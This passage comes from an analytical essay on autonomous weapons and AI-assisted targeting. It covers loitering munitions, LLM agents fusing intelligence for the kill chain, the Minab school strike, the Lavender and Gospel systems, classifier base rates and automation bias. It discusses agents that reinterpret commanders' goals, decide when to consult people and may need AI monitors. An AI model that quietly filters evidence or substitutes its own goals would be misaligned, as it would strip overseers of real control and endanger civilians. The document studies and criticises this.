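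The two Patriot cases still differ, because nobody decided to attack the F-18, or even to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to attack the object on their screen, though they were wrong about what it was.

### Whether a person has chosen the target

Paul Scharre considers this kind of choice the most important difference between autonomous weapons and most older ones. In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), he told delegates that the two differ in the task they perform, not necessarily in intelligence. A homing missile may steer itself, but a person has launched it at a specific target. With an autonomous weapon, the machine decides that "this particular target will be engaged with force."

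Two weapons that destroy radars make the distinction clearer. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometers and flies at more than 1,200 kilometers an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. It has no time to search, so anyone who fires it without knowing of a particular radar will probably waste it. The slower Harpy can fly 500 kilometers, which takes at least 2.7 hours, and its operator needs to know only that there may be radars in the area. Scharre and Horowitz, who give these figures, point out that a loitering weapon's sensor may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The longer flight changes what people have to know, and therefore decide, before launch.

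This is a good answer to the parity argument for homing missiles. Most of the eight decades of precedent are weapons like the Fido, which people fired at something they had already chosen to attack. The Sense and Destroy Armor round belongs with them, because the gunners had chosen the group of vehicles. But Scharre admits "a few rare exceptions," and several of them are in the table. Nobody chose which particular submarine a CAPTOR would sink, or chooses which particular radar a Harpy hits. A defender of parity can still appeal to these weapons, because the task of choosing the particular target has already passed to the machine.

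Mark Gubrud (2015), who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, doubts that Scharre's line will hold. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires a human to select the target but doesn't specify how, so a person might do it by name, location, type or behavior. If describing a type is enough, the officer in version 4 has selected the launcher. Gubrud's main example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, though its manufacturer depicted it finding an enemy fleet and picking out one ship to attack, all without contact with a human.

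Gubrud would instead call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention, which includes many homing missiles. He doesn't infer that the new weapons are acceptable because they resemble old ones. He would exempt certain existing classes from a treaty, since nobody could plausibly ban them all, and prohibit the hunting weapons. The parity argument is vulnerable because someone who is sure that the new weapons are wrong, and who agrees that the old ones are just like them, can conclude that the old ones were wrong too.

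His criticism of the definition is fair, but the HARM and the Harpy still differ. The person who fires a HARM knows of a radar and has decided to destroy it. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile falls between the two and is hard to classify.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz observes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that nearly everyone in the debate, from governments to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, agrees that autonomous weapons "differ fundamentally" from the weapons militaries use today. This is a problem for the parity argument if it relies on what people have accepted, because the same people mostly don't think their acceptance covers the new weapons.

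But the agreement is weak evidence of a moral difference. Horowitz takes it to mean that the category includes only weapons that work appreciably differently from current ones, which would make the difference partly a matter of definition. For single munitions, he finds no significant ethical difference between an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one and "arguably even a bullet," because a person decides to launch each of them, presumably with sufficient information. He is more worried about armed drones that patrol for insurgents and software that plans whole operations.

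### Why small steps don't make the two ends alike

The parity argument is most persuasive when it presents the weapons as a series. The Fido torpedo steered itself toward a submarine. The Sense and Destroy Armor round chose among vehicles in a small circle, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile searched a much larger area, and the Harpy can search for hours. Each weapon does only a little more than the one before it, so it can seem arbitrary to object to the Harpy but not the Fido.

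But as with the sedated patient, each item in a series can be like the next without the first being like the last. If engineers built a series of missiles between the HARM and the Harpy, each able to fly one minute longer than the one before, it would take about 158 steps to get from four and a half minutes to 2.7 hours. No single step would seem to matter, yet the operator would have to choose a radar for the first missile and not for the last. They could still aim the last missile at a radar they knew about, but if they didn't, no human would have chosen what it destroyed.

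Writers on autonomous weapons often describe a spectrum with anti-personnel mines at one end and human beings at the other. The spectrum is useful for comparing the complexity of weapons, but it is also a counterexample to the argument from small steps. Engineers could in principle fill it with machines, each slightly more capable than the one before. If small steps between two things proved that they were the same in kind, laying a mine would be the same kind of act as posting a sentry. Hardly anyone believes that, since a sentry can recognize a child and refuse to shoot.

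Some of the steps aren't small, either. A Patriot operator can change from semi-automatic to automatic mode with a switch, yet Hawley describes a "discontinuity" between the two. In semi-automatic mode the operator decides whether to fire, and in automatic mode they have to notice a mistake in time to stop it. Hawley considers these jobs qualitatively different and says people are very poor at the second. He is writing about human performance rather than morality, but his example shows that a minor change to a machine can transform its operator's job.

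None of this proves that the two ends of the series differ in kind. Horowitz describes a "murky gulf" between an unguided bomb and a drone that selects whom to hunt, but such a gulf could also separate two acts that differ only in degree. The parity argument still shows that anyone who objects to version 4 must, to be consistent, also object to the CAPTOR or explain what makes it different. They can point to the civilians on the road, but that objection is about risk and would not apply if the launcher stood in an empty desert. If they object because no human chose this launcher and its crew, the objection applies equally to the CAPTOR, which could have drowned a whole submarine crew that nobody had decided to attack.

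## Detection: when AI decides what evidence people see

The CAPTOR ran every phase by itself, so it is easy to see what people gave up by using it. In version 2 of the launcher strike, people seem to give up much less. Software marks the truck, but people still identify it, consider the traffic on the road and give the order. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks people can lose their say over a strike even at this early stage. Her argument is about data fusion, which means combining information from many sources into a single picture, and a kind of software that may soon do much of this work.

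### From many reports to one picture

Suppose the army looking for the launcher has four pieces of information. A radar has traced the rockets back to some woods, a drone has filmed a truck there, a patrol has reported a farmer's truck in the same woods, and a listening post has intercepted a call about fuel. Fusion software first converts all four to the same map coordinate system, clock and labels.

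The software then works out which items concern the same object. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, gives the example of a vehicle that radar measures at 45 miles an hour and a camera at 38. The two sensors watch from different angles and report with different delays, so the readings probably come from the same vehicle. If two sources really conflict, the software has to favor one. A simple program shows whichever reading has the highest confidence score, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agree.

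A headquarters may receive hundreds of feeds, far more than its staff can read, so the software ranks the items and drops whatever it rates as noise, repetition or unreliable reporting. The rest goes onto one screen, where the analyst sees a marker in the woods. If the software has dropped the patrol's report about the farmer, the screen may not show that the report existed.

The US military already uses this kind of software. Its main system, Palantir's Maven, takes in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and flags possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Anduril sells a similar platform called Lattice, which can also recommend sending a drone for another look when the data is poor.

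People decide in advance what older fusion software should look for. For example, it may raise an alert when something crosses a perimeter. A commander who learns halfway through an operation that the enemy is holding a hostage can't tell the software to search for the hostage unless somebody anticipated that need and wrote the code for it.

An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would work differently. It takes an order in plain language, plans the steps, uses other programs and sensors to carry them out, checks the results, and repeats until its checks indicate that it has met the goal. Davidovic imagines a commander who tells such an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothing, and reports which truck is most likely to be carrying the hostage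 and why.

The agent also decides what to look for next and when to ask a person. With older software, people set when the program must stop for human input, such as when its confidence falls below a minimum level. An agent might instead draw on an earlier case in which tree shade changed the apparent color of an enemy vehicle, and accept a lower confidence level or send another sensor to check. People can still write a rule about when the agent must consult them, but the language model may be the one interpreting it.

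### The Pentagon's plans for agents

Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far any military has got with such agents. The United States clearly intends to try. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, lists seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

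The strategy is a memo from the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, and most of it is about speed. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he tells the department's AI office to measure how quickly each project deploys. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He doesn't define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what people want. The memo sets no standard for what people must judge for themselves in a strike, though its classified annexes might.

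MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Department of War launched Agent Network on June 25, 2026, and that one of its first uses is to be "predictive targeting." The department's own *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders within seconds. It also repeats the Pentagon's assurance that commanders make every decision. That rules out version 4, but it doesn't address Davidovic's concern about who decides which facts and options reach the commander.

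### How judgment moves to the machine

Davidovic argues that what makes these agents useful also takes decisions away from people. She is concerned with both normative authority, the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally, and epistemic authority, which she uses to mean the right and obligation to form the beliefs on which those choices rest.

The first feature is initiative. An agent that decides whether it has enough evidence, or whether to involve a person, makes choices with serious consequences for whoever is in the woods. It also has to interpret what it receives. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number, the agent may treat the mismatch itself as significant. A person who sees only the result may not be able to tell how the agent reached it.

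Goal-seeking affects how an agent interprets the commander's order. Told to maintain air superiority over a sector, an agent would break the order into smaller goals, such as surveillance and interception, and reorder them when a new radar track appears. By then it is pursuing its own version of what the commander wanted. Its memory also affects how it assesses threats. It might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating hours later because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. It can therefore treat two situations differently when they look identical to the operator, who has trouble telling whether the agent used information she didn't have or made a mistake.

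This matters only if human judgment is required at that point. Davidovic observes that governments and scholars widely agree that it is required somewhere, but disagree about where and why. She therefore looks for a minimum requirement that any of them could accept. She proposes that human judgment counts only if people could point to it when explaining and justifying the outcome. She uses "explanation" in its ordinary sense, to mean the factors someone would mention first if asked why the army hit this target and not another.

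Davidovic argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis usually do most to determine which target an army hits. If an agent performs them, its choices explain the outcome rather than human ones. People may still be present in that part of the kill chain, but their judgment no longer serves its purpose. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use agents of this kind for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

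Her conclusion covers only some AI. She accepts that human control can reduce the risks of software that merely recognizes objects. The program in version 2 could be that kind of software, since it marks a truck in video that the analyst can watch herself.

### Three objections and the prosecutor

One objection is that people already exercised judgment when they designed and tested the agent. Deveraux takes a similar view, that the loop includes design. Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide at every step, but she thinks their judgment can become so distant from the outcome that it no longer serves its purpose. An agent that rewrites its goals and changes its plan as circumstances change may act in ways that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain.

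One objection is that people could also supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgment. But she doubts that people could follow so many decisions at such speed, so a second AI system would have to monitor them. Whoever supervised that system would be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, rather than whether there is a launcher in the woods. She leaves open whether such supervision could be enough.

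The most natural objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone who looked like the suspect was near the scene of a murder, and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out that the suspect has an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. What the officer included and omitted mostly explains why this happened. The prosecutor's decision was necessary for the charges, but it explains very little.

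A commander who approves a strike based on the evidence an AI agent shows her would be in the prosecutor's position. She might reason well about everything on the screen and still order an attack on a farmer.

The comparison works best when the person approving lacks a decisive fact and has no way to discover it. But a prosecutor can ask whether the suspect has an alibi, and an analyst can open the drone video or ask for the patrol reports if the system allows it and she has time. In version 2, the army destroys the launcher because an analyst recognizes the shape under the netting and an officer judges that the road is clear. They looked at this truck because of the marker, but much of what followed resulted from their own judgment. If the officer had refused, the crew would have survived because of her refusal.

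Davidovic's test is also ambiguous about how much human judgment has to explain. One passage requires it to be "a key part of an explanation," while another requires only that it form at least a part of one. The weaker standard is easy to meet whenever an officer could have refused for reasons of her own. The stronger one is much harder to meet, and people may fail it even when no AI is involved.

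### When people do the filtering

The police officer in the example is human, and armies have always relied on people who pass on some information and leave out the rest. In version 1, an analyst might watch nine hours of video and tell the officer about two minutes of it, and the officer also relies on a colleague's summary of the patrol reports. If an approval is empty whenever someone else has selected the evidence, then many commanders' approvals were empty long before language models existed.

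Davidovic's test suggests a good answer, though she doesn't spell it out. The test requires human judgment somewhere in the explanation of a strike, not necessarily the commander's. An analyst who leaves out the patrol's report has judged that the farmer's truck doesn't matter, and that judgment helps explain the strike, but if an AI agent leaves the report out, perhaps nobody has made that judgment.

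Fixed software falls between these cases. If an engineer writes a rule that drops patrol reports more than 12 hours old, nobody considers the report about the farmer, but someone has considered reports of that type and decided that the army can do without them. This is a judgment about a type of case, like the officer's target profile in version 4. An agent that works out for itself which reports are stale might follow a standard that no person has considered.

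This doesn't make it safer to have people filter the evidence. An analyst can be tired, biased or in a hurry, and a farmer who dies because a person overlooked him is harmed as much as one overlooked by an AI. An AI agent could also read every report, including those no analyst would have time to open. The largest recent case of a strike on the wrong building shows how much damage people and old databases can do.

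### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base.

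Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had produced the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Sources also told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

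The correct information existed. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. An American official told the Associated Press that military records had identified the building as a school years earlier but that this information never properly reached the targeting systems, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*.

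This was a failure of data fusion, because two contradictory records were never combined. The people who approved the target were in much the same position as the prosecutor, with the exculpatory evidence in another database.

It is much less clear whether AI had any part in it. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The site went into Maven with its wrong classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Other outlets, including The Straits Times in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran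 school strike past November midterms*, have repeated the finding about overreliance, but they credit the Bloomberg investigation and don't confirm it independently.

The public evidence doesn't show that AI helped cause the error. The wrong classification was already in the database, and none of these accounts identifies a mistake that Maven made with correct data or a report that it hid. Maven uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, but that doesn't establish that Claude was involved with this target. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran. The officials complain that people trusted the software to do a check that, according to its maker, it was never meant to do.

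Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, this is hard to reconcile with the earlier account, in which staff were waiting for Maven to warn them, unless the alerts were in a different program or the two accounts concern different people.

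People had removed other safeguards. Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Nobody from the civilian harm units reviewed the Minab site, although officials don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence."

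The Pentagon's own report could still change this account. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but in October Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold it back until after the midterm elections.

Minab supports Davidovic's claim that the selection of evidence can matter more than the final approval, but not the idea that this problem begins with AI. An agent with access to both systems might have found the analyst's note and shown it to someone. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and it has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. But if staff come to rely on that function, a target that passes it may get even less human attention than the school did.

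### How far is too far

Davidovic describes human judgment as becoming "too far removed" from the outcome, which suggests a scale. An analyst who reads the patrol's report and sets it aside is close to the strike. The engineer whose rule drops old reports is further away, and a developer whose agent invents such rules is further still. If a second agent supervises the first, the nearest human may know nothing about trucks or patrols. Davidovic says that where judgment becomes too distant is one of the most important questions in the debate, and she doesn't claim to have settled it.

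A gradual change can end in a difference of kind, as it does when the sedated patient's consent disappears by degrees. At the far end of the scale, no human judgment about the evidence explains why the army attacked this truck. This factual difference is also a moral difference of kind only if the absence of human judgment is itself a reason against the killing.

Davidovic lists four purposes people have had in asking for human judgment: safety, attributing responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. Safety doesn't make AI-run killing different in kind. A careless analyst and a careless agent could both cause an attack on the wrong truck, and if the agent made fewer mistakes, safety would be a reason to use it. Responsibility or dignity might make the difference, but Davidovic doesn't defend either at length in her paper. She presents them as reasons others have given, and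 argues that an approval without substance won't serve them. She therefore shows how a strike can be explained without human judgment even when a person signs the order, but not that the killing is then a different kind of act.

Her practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic, and she warns that insisting on a human signature can distract from safeguards that would do more good. She advises militaries to test the agents under realistic conditions with the people who will use them, and to set some of the agent's instructions so that they don't depend on the language model's interpretation. An army could, for example, require that every report of civilians near a possible target appear on the analyst's screen in its original words. A person would then have decided in advance that the agent may never leave out the farmer, though the agent would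 still choose most of the evidence.

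## Identification: when a person approves the machine's choice

Even when the screen shows the patrol's report about the farmer, someone or something must still identify the truck. In version 3 of the launcher strike, software identifies it, and an officer only approves or refuses the strike the software recommends. The value of her approval depends on how the software chooses its label and what she can do to check that label.

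### From data to a recommendation

The software in version 3 is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Engineers train it on examples whose categories they already know, such as thousands of images of rocket launchers and thousands of images of other trucks. During training, the program adjusts itself until the features it measures separate the two groups as well as possible. Given a new image, it measures the same features and combines them into a single score, such as 0.87 for "rocket launcher."

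That number means that the object resembles the launchers in the training images much more than it resembles the other trucks. An officer could easily misread it to mean that 87 out of 100 such objects are launchers. That reading is justified only if engineers have checked how often objects with that score turn out to be launchers where the army is fighting.

The features also needn't be ones a person would choose. Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, describes a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs in photographs by the background, because the wolves tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. If most of the launchers in an army's training images stood among trees, a program could similarly give a higher score to any truck parked in the woods.

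The software presents an object as a target when its score is above a cut-off that somebody has chosen. A higher cut-off keeps more farm trucks off the army's list but also misses more launchers. If the two groups' scores overlap at all, no cut-off avoids both errors. Whoever sets it therefore decides how many wrong targets to accept in order to find more of the right ones. An engineer can measure that trade-off but has no special authority to say what it should be. The officer who approves the recommendations may not know where the cut-off is.

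Classifying people is harder, because a camera can't record whether someone belongs to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a method called positive-unlabeled learning, in which engineers give the program data about people the military already suspects, plus data about a much larger population that nobody has sorted. The program identifies what the suspects have in common and searches for the same characteristics in everyone else. Because the unsorted group contains both civilians and undiscovered fighters, engineers have no set of confirmed civilians on which to count the program's mistakes, and they have to investigate a sample of the flagged people by hand.

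### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Suppose an army screens 100,000 people in a city, of whom 1,000 are fighters. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else. The list then contains 900 fighters and 990 other people, so only about 48 percent of the 1,890 people on it are fighters.

The classifier rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter, but civilians outnumber fighters 99 to 1, so many civilians still end up on the list. Statisticians call the fighters' share of the population the base rate. An official could truthfully call this classifier 99 percent accurate, since it sorts 98,910 of the 100,000 people correctly. An officer who heard that figure might assume that anyone on the list was almost certainly a fighter, when the chance is slightly less than half.

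The result depends on the cut-off and the base rate. In the table, the stricter cut-off flags 60 percent of the fighters and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| Fighters among 100,000 people | Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Original | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1,000 | Stricter | 600 | 99 | 86% |
| 10,000 | Original | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

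Raising the cut-off removes 891 civilians from the list, but also 300 fighters. In a city with ten times as many fighters, the original cut-off produces a list made up mostly of fighters. An army that tests its classifier in one place can therefore badly misjudge how well the classifier will perform in another.

An officer who approves every name leaves all 990 civilians on the list. Suppose instead that an analyst has time to look for other evidence about each person, such as drone video or a patrol report. If she catches four out of five wrong flags and mistakenly drops one fighter in ten, the list shrinks to 810 fighters and 198 civilians, so 80 percent of the people on it are fighters. She improves the list because she uses evidence the classifier didn't have. If she only rereads the phone records that produced the score, she will probably find the score convincing.

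### Lavender and Gospel

Much of the public debate about approving such lists concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The Israeli military used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb. A second system, Lavender, rated people, though the military disputes that description.

In November 2023, +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister outlet Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation that described Gospel from interviews with current and former intelligence personnel. The system's recommendations included attacks on the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the army's AI produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with 50 a year in the same territory in the past. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person would go over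 each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them." Another source said the unit's staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

The Israeli military said Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported in mid-December that critics called the system unproven. By then, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets. The investigation gives no error rate for Gospel, so it doesn't show whether the pace reduced accuracy.

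+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on how closely they resembled known operatives. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists features that could raise a person's rating in such a system. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, which many civilians do in a war.

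About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

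B.'s check came before a separate assessment of how many civilians the strike would kill. Two of the officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the army could bomb him. B.'s check couldn't reveal whether Lavender had marked the wrong man. He said most of the mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

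Lavender's 90 percent is the share of flagged people who really were affiliated with Hamas, whereas the 90 percent in the hypothetical is the share of fighters whom the classifier flagged. In the hypothetical, 48 percent of flagged people were fighters, so Lavender did much better on this measure. But it was used on a far larger population. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If a tenth of those were mistakes, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, even though that is less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's residents.

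The error rate at the peak may well have been higher. B. said that the army attacked at a lower cut-off on days without enough targets, and that the system began to mark police officers and civil defense workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. The sample can't show how often the system was wrong at those settings. Being affiliated with Hamas is also not the same as fighting for it. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defense workers, which would make the system more likely to select people who communicate like them.

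The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said that for each target, its directives require analysts to verify the target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians.

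Part of this denial is hard to accept. Human Rights Watch points to a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in 2021. The organization believes the tool was either Lavender or another based on the same technology.

It is harder to establish how carefully people checked the names. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, so an independent check may have been required but rarely done. But all six officers are anonymous, and their accounts don't fully agree. The army supposedly approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools. *What is Human in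 Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, it attributes the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

If the officers' account is right, the short checks were a policy. The army had told B. and his colleagues to treat the machine's output essentially as an order, so they hadn't slipped into trusting it too much. Some of them defended the policy. One said verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

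### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People can also trust a machine too much without being ordered to. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of this automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as staff may have done before the attack on the school in Minab. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment.

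Researchers have seldom tested either failing on military personnel. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they told participants that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

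The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but the ratio is similar.) Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, 8.5 percent against 4.6 percent, while the public's rate barely differed between the two. In the easier rounds, where participants could have spotted a mistake by looking carefully at the picture, the public followed the AI's wrong advice in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest training may be the reason.

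The result might also reflect skill. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to insist on her first answer. The cadets were volunteers doing a short exercise in which nobody could die, and the two groups took part three years apart. The experiment is weak evidence about how an officer would behave on her fiftieth approval of the day, but it counts against the idea that soldiers inevitably follow a machine's advice.

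The participants also did not defer much more to AI than to people. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases after advice from an AI and 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap among the young, educated members of the public was also not significant. In the full sample of 9,000 adults from which those 702 came, the differences between types of advice were significant, so some people may give more weight to advice from a machine. In this experiment, though, people's tendency to follow bad advice mostly did not depend on whether it came from an AI or a human.

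Trusting a machine too little can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. A stricter rule about human approval wouldn't have helped the passengers, because the people giving approval made the mistake.

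Reliable software can make human checking worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Similarly, B. said that officers at first checked that Lavender hadn't made a mistake, but stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

It can even be reasonable for an officer to stop checking the program's choices. If the program is right about 90 of every 100 objects and the officer, at a quick glance, is right about 75, she will make more mistakes by overruling it whenever they disagree than by deferring to it. Unless she has better evidence or more time, she should defer. But then she approves the identification without contributing to it.

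### Why control is hard to make meaningful

Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people can keep morally meaningful control over weapons that use AI, including those that need a person's approval to fire. She argues that such control requires the person to see herself as morally responsible, know enough to foresee the likely outcome, and decide through her own reasoning, without undue influence. Schwarz thinks AI makes this harder by limiting how people think, what they know and how much time they have.

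People reason deliberately about unfamiliar or weighty matters but handle routine ones automatically, ignoring doubts and gaps in the evidence. Interfaces that offer a ready answer encourage automatic reasoning, and Schwarz warns that they can make approving a strike routine. She accepts that training and long experience with a system might correct the habit. But AI systems need frequent updates, so an officer who has learned when to distrust one version may soon be working with another.

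An officer also needs to know what a recommendation is based on. Schwarz compares an AI system with a human commander whose order to kill puts people with darker skin at a disadvantage. The operator probably knows something about the commander's background and prejudices, so she may recognize that she should challenge the order. If the same bias is hidden in training data, she has no such warning.

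Speed makes both problems worse. Schwarz argues that recommendations from a predictive system create urgency, which pushes people to act when they should deliberate. Militaries want these systems partly because targeting with them takes fewer people and less time. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This leaves far fewer people to notice that something is wrong with a target.

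Schwarz's argument about knowledge is the strongest of these, though it doesn't apply equally to every target. If the software labels a truck in a drone video, the officer can watch the video and look for the launch tubes herself. If it gives a man a rating of 83 based on hundreds of details about his phone and his contacts, she has nothing comparable to look at. This difference also appeared in the West Point experiment, where a key feature of the aircraft was hidden in the harder rounds and nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, but an army at war can't leave out the hard cases.

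Schwarz accepts, following the scholar Lucy Suchman, that other people's reasoning is hidden from us, as a machine's is. An analyst may know no more about a paid informant than about a classifier. She can at least question the informant or ask another officer who has dealt with him, but if she never does, her approval of his tip is as empty as B.'s stamp.

### Minotaurs

Militaries often describe people and AI as a team. Paul Scharre has compared such a team to a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful animal body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many future teams to be more like a minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body. The AI would choose targets and set goals, and people would do what it told them.

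Their reason is that AI has progressed faster at mental tasks than robots have at physical ones. A computer can combine data from many sensors to pick out an enemy tank, but a robot still struggles to carry ammunition through mud or search a building. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way, with software deciding what to collect and from which shelf, and workers fetching it. Soldiers who load and fire a gun at targets a computer has chosen are working as part of a minotaur.

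Sparrow and Henschke argue that a team with a person in the loop is still a minotaur if that person is unlikely to overrule the machine, whatever the designers call the team. They suspect this is true of the Phalanx gun on warships. They also predict that an AI's advice will come to have the force of an order, because a soldier who ignores a reliable system puts her comrades at risk. According to the officers, Lavender's output already had that force in late 2023.

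Sparrow and Henschke think minotaur teams will win battles and save their own side's soldiers. They regard both as serious moral reasons to use such teams, and they don't conclude that armies should refuse to do so. They also admit that much of what seems wrong with taking orders from a machine, such as becoming a tool for someone else's purposes, can happen to soldiers under human commanders.

Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur also depends on who is counted as part of it. B. and Lavender alone form a minotaur. If the team also includes the commanders who set the cut-off and told B. not to look further, people are in charge again. But as with Deveraux's wider loop, including the commanders doesn't add a judgment about the man whose name came up.

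### What a nominal approval adds

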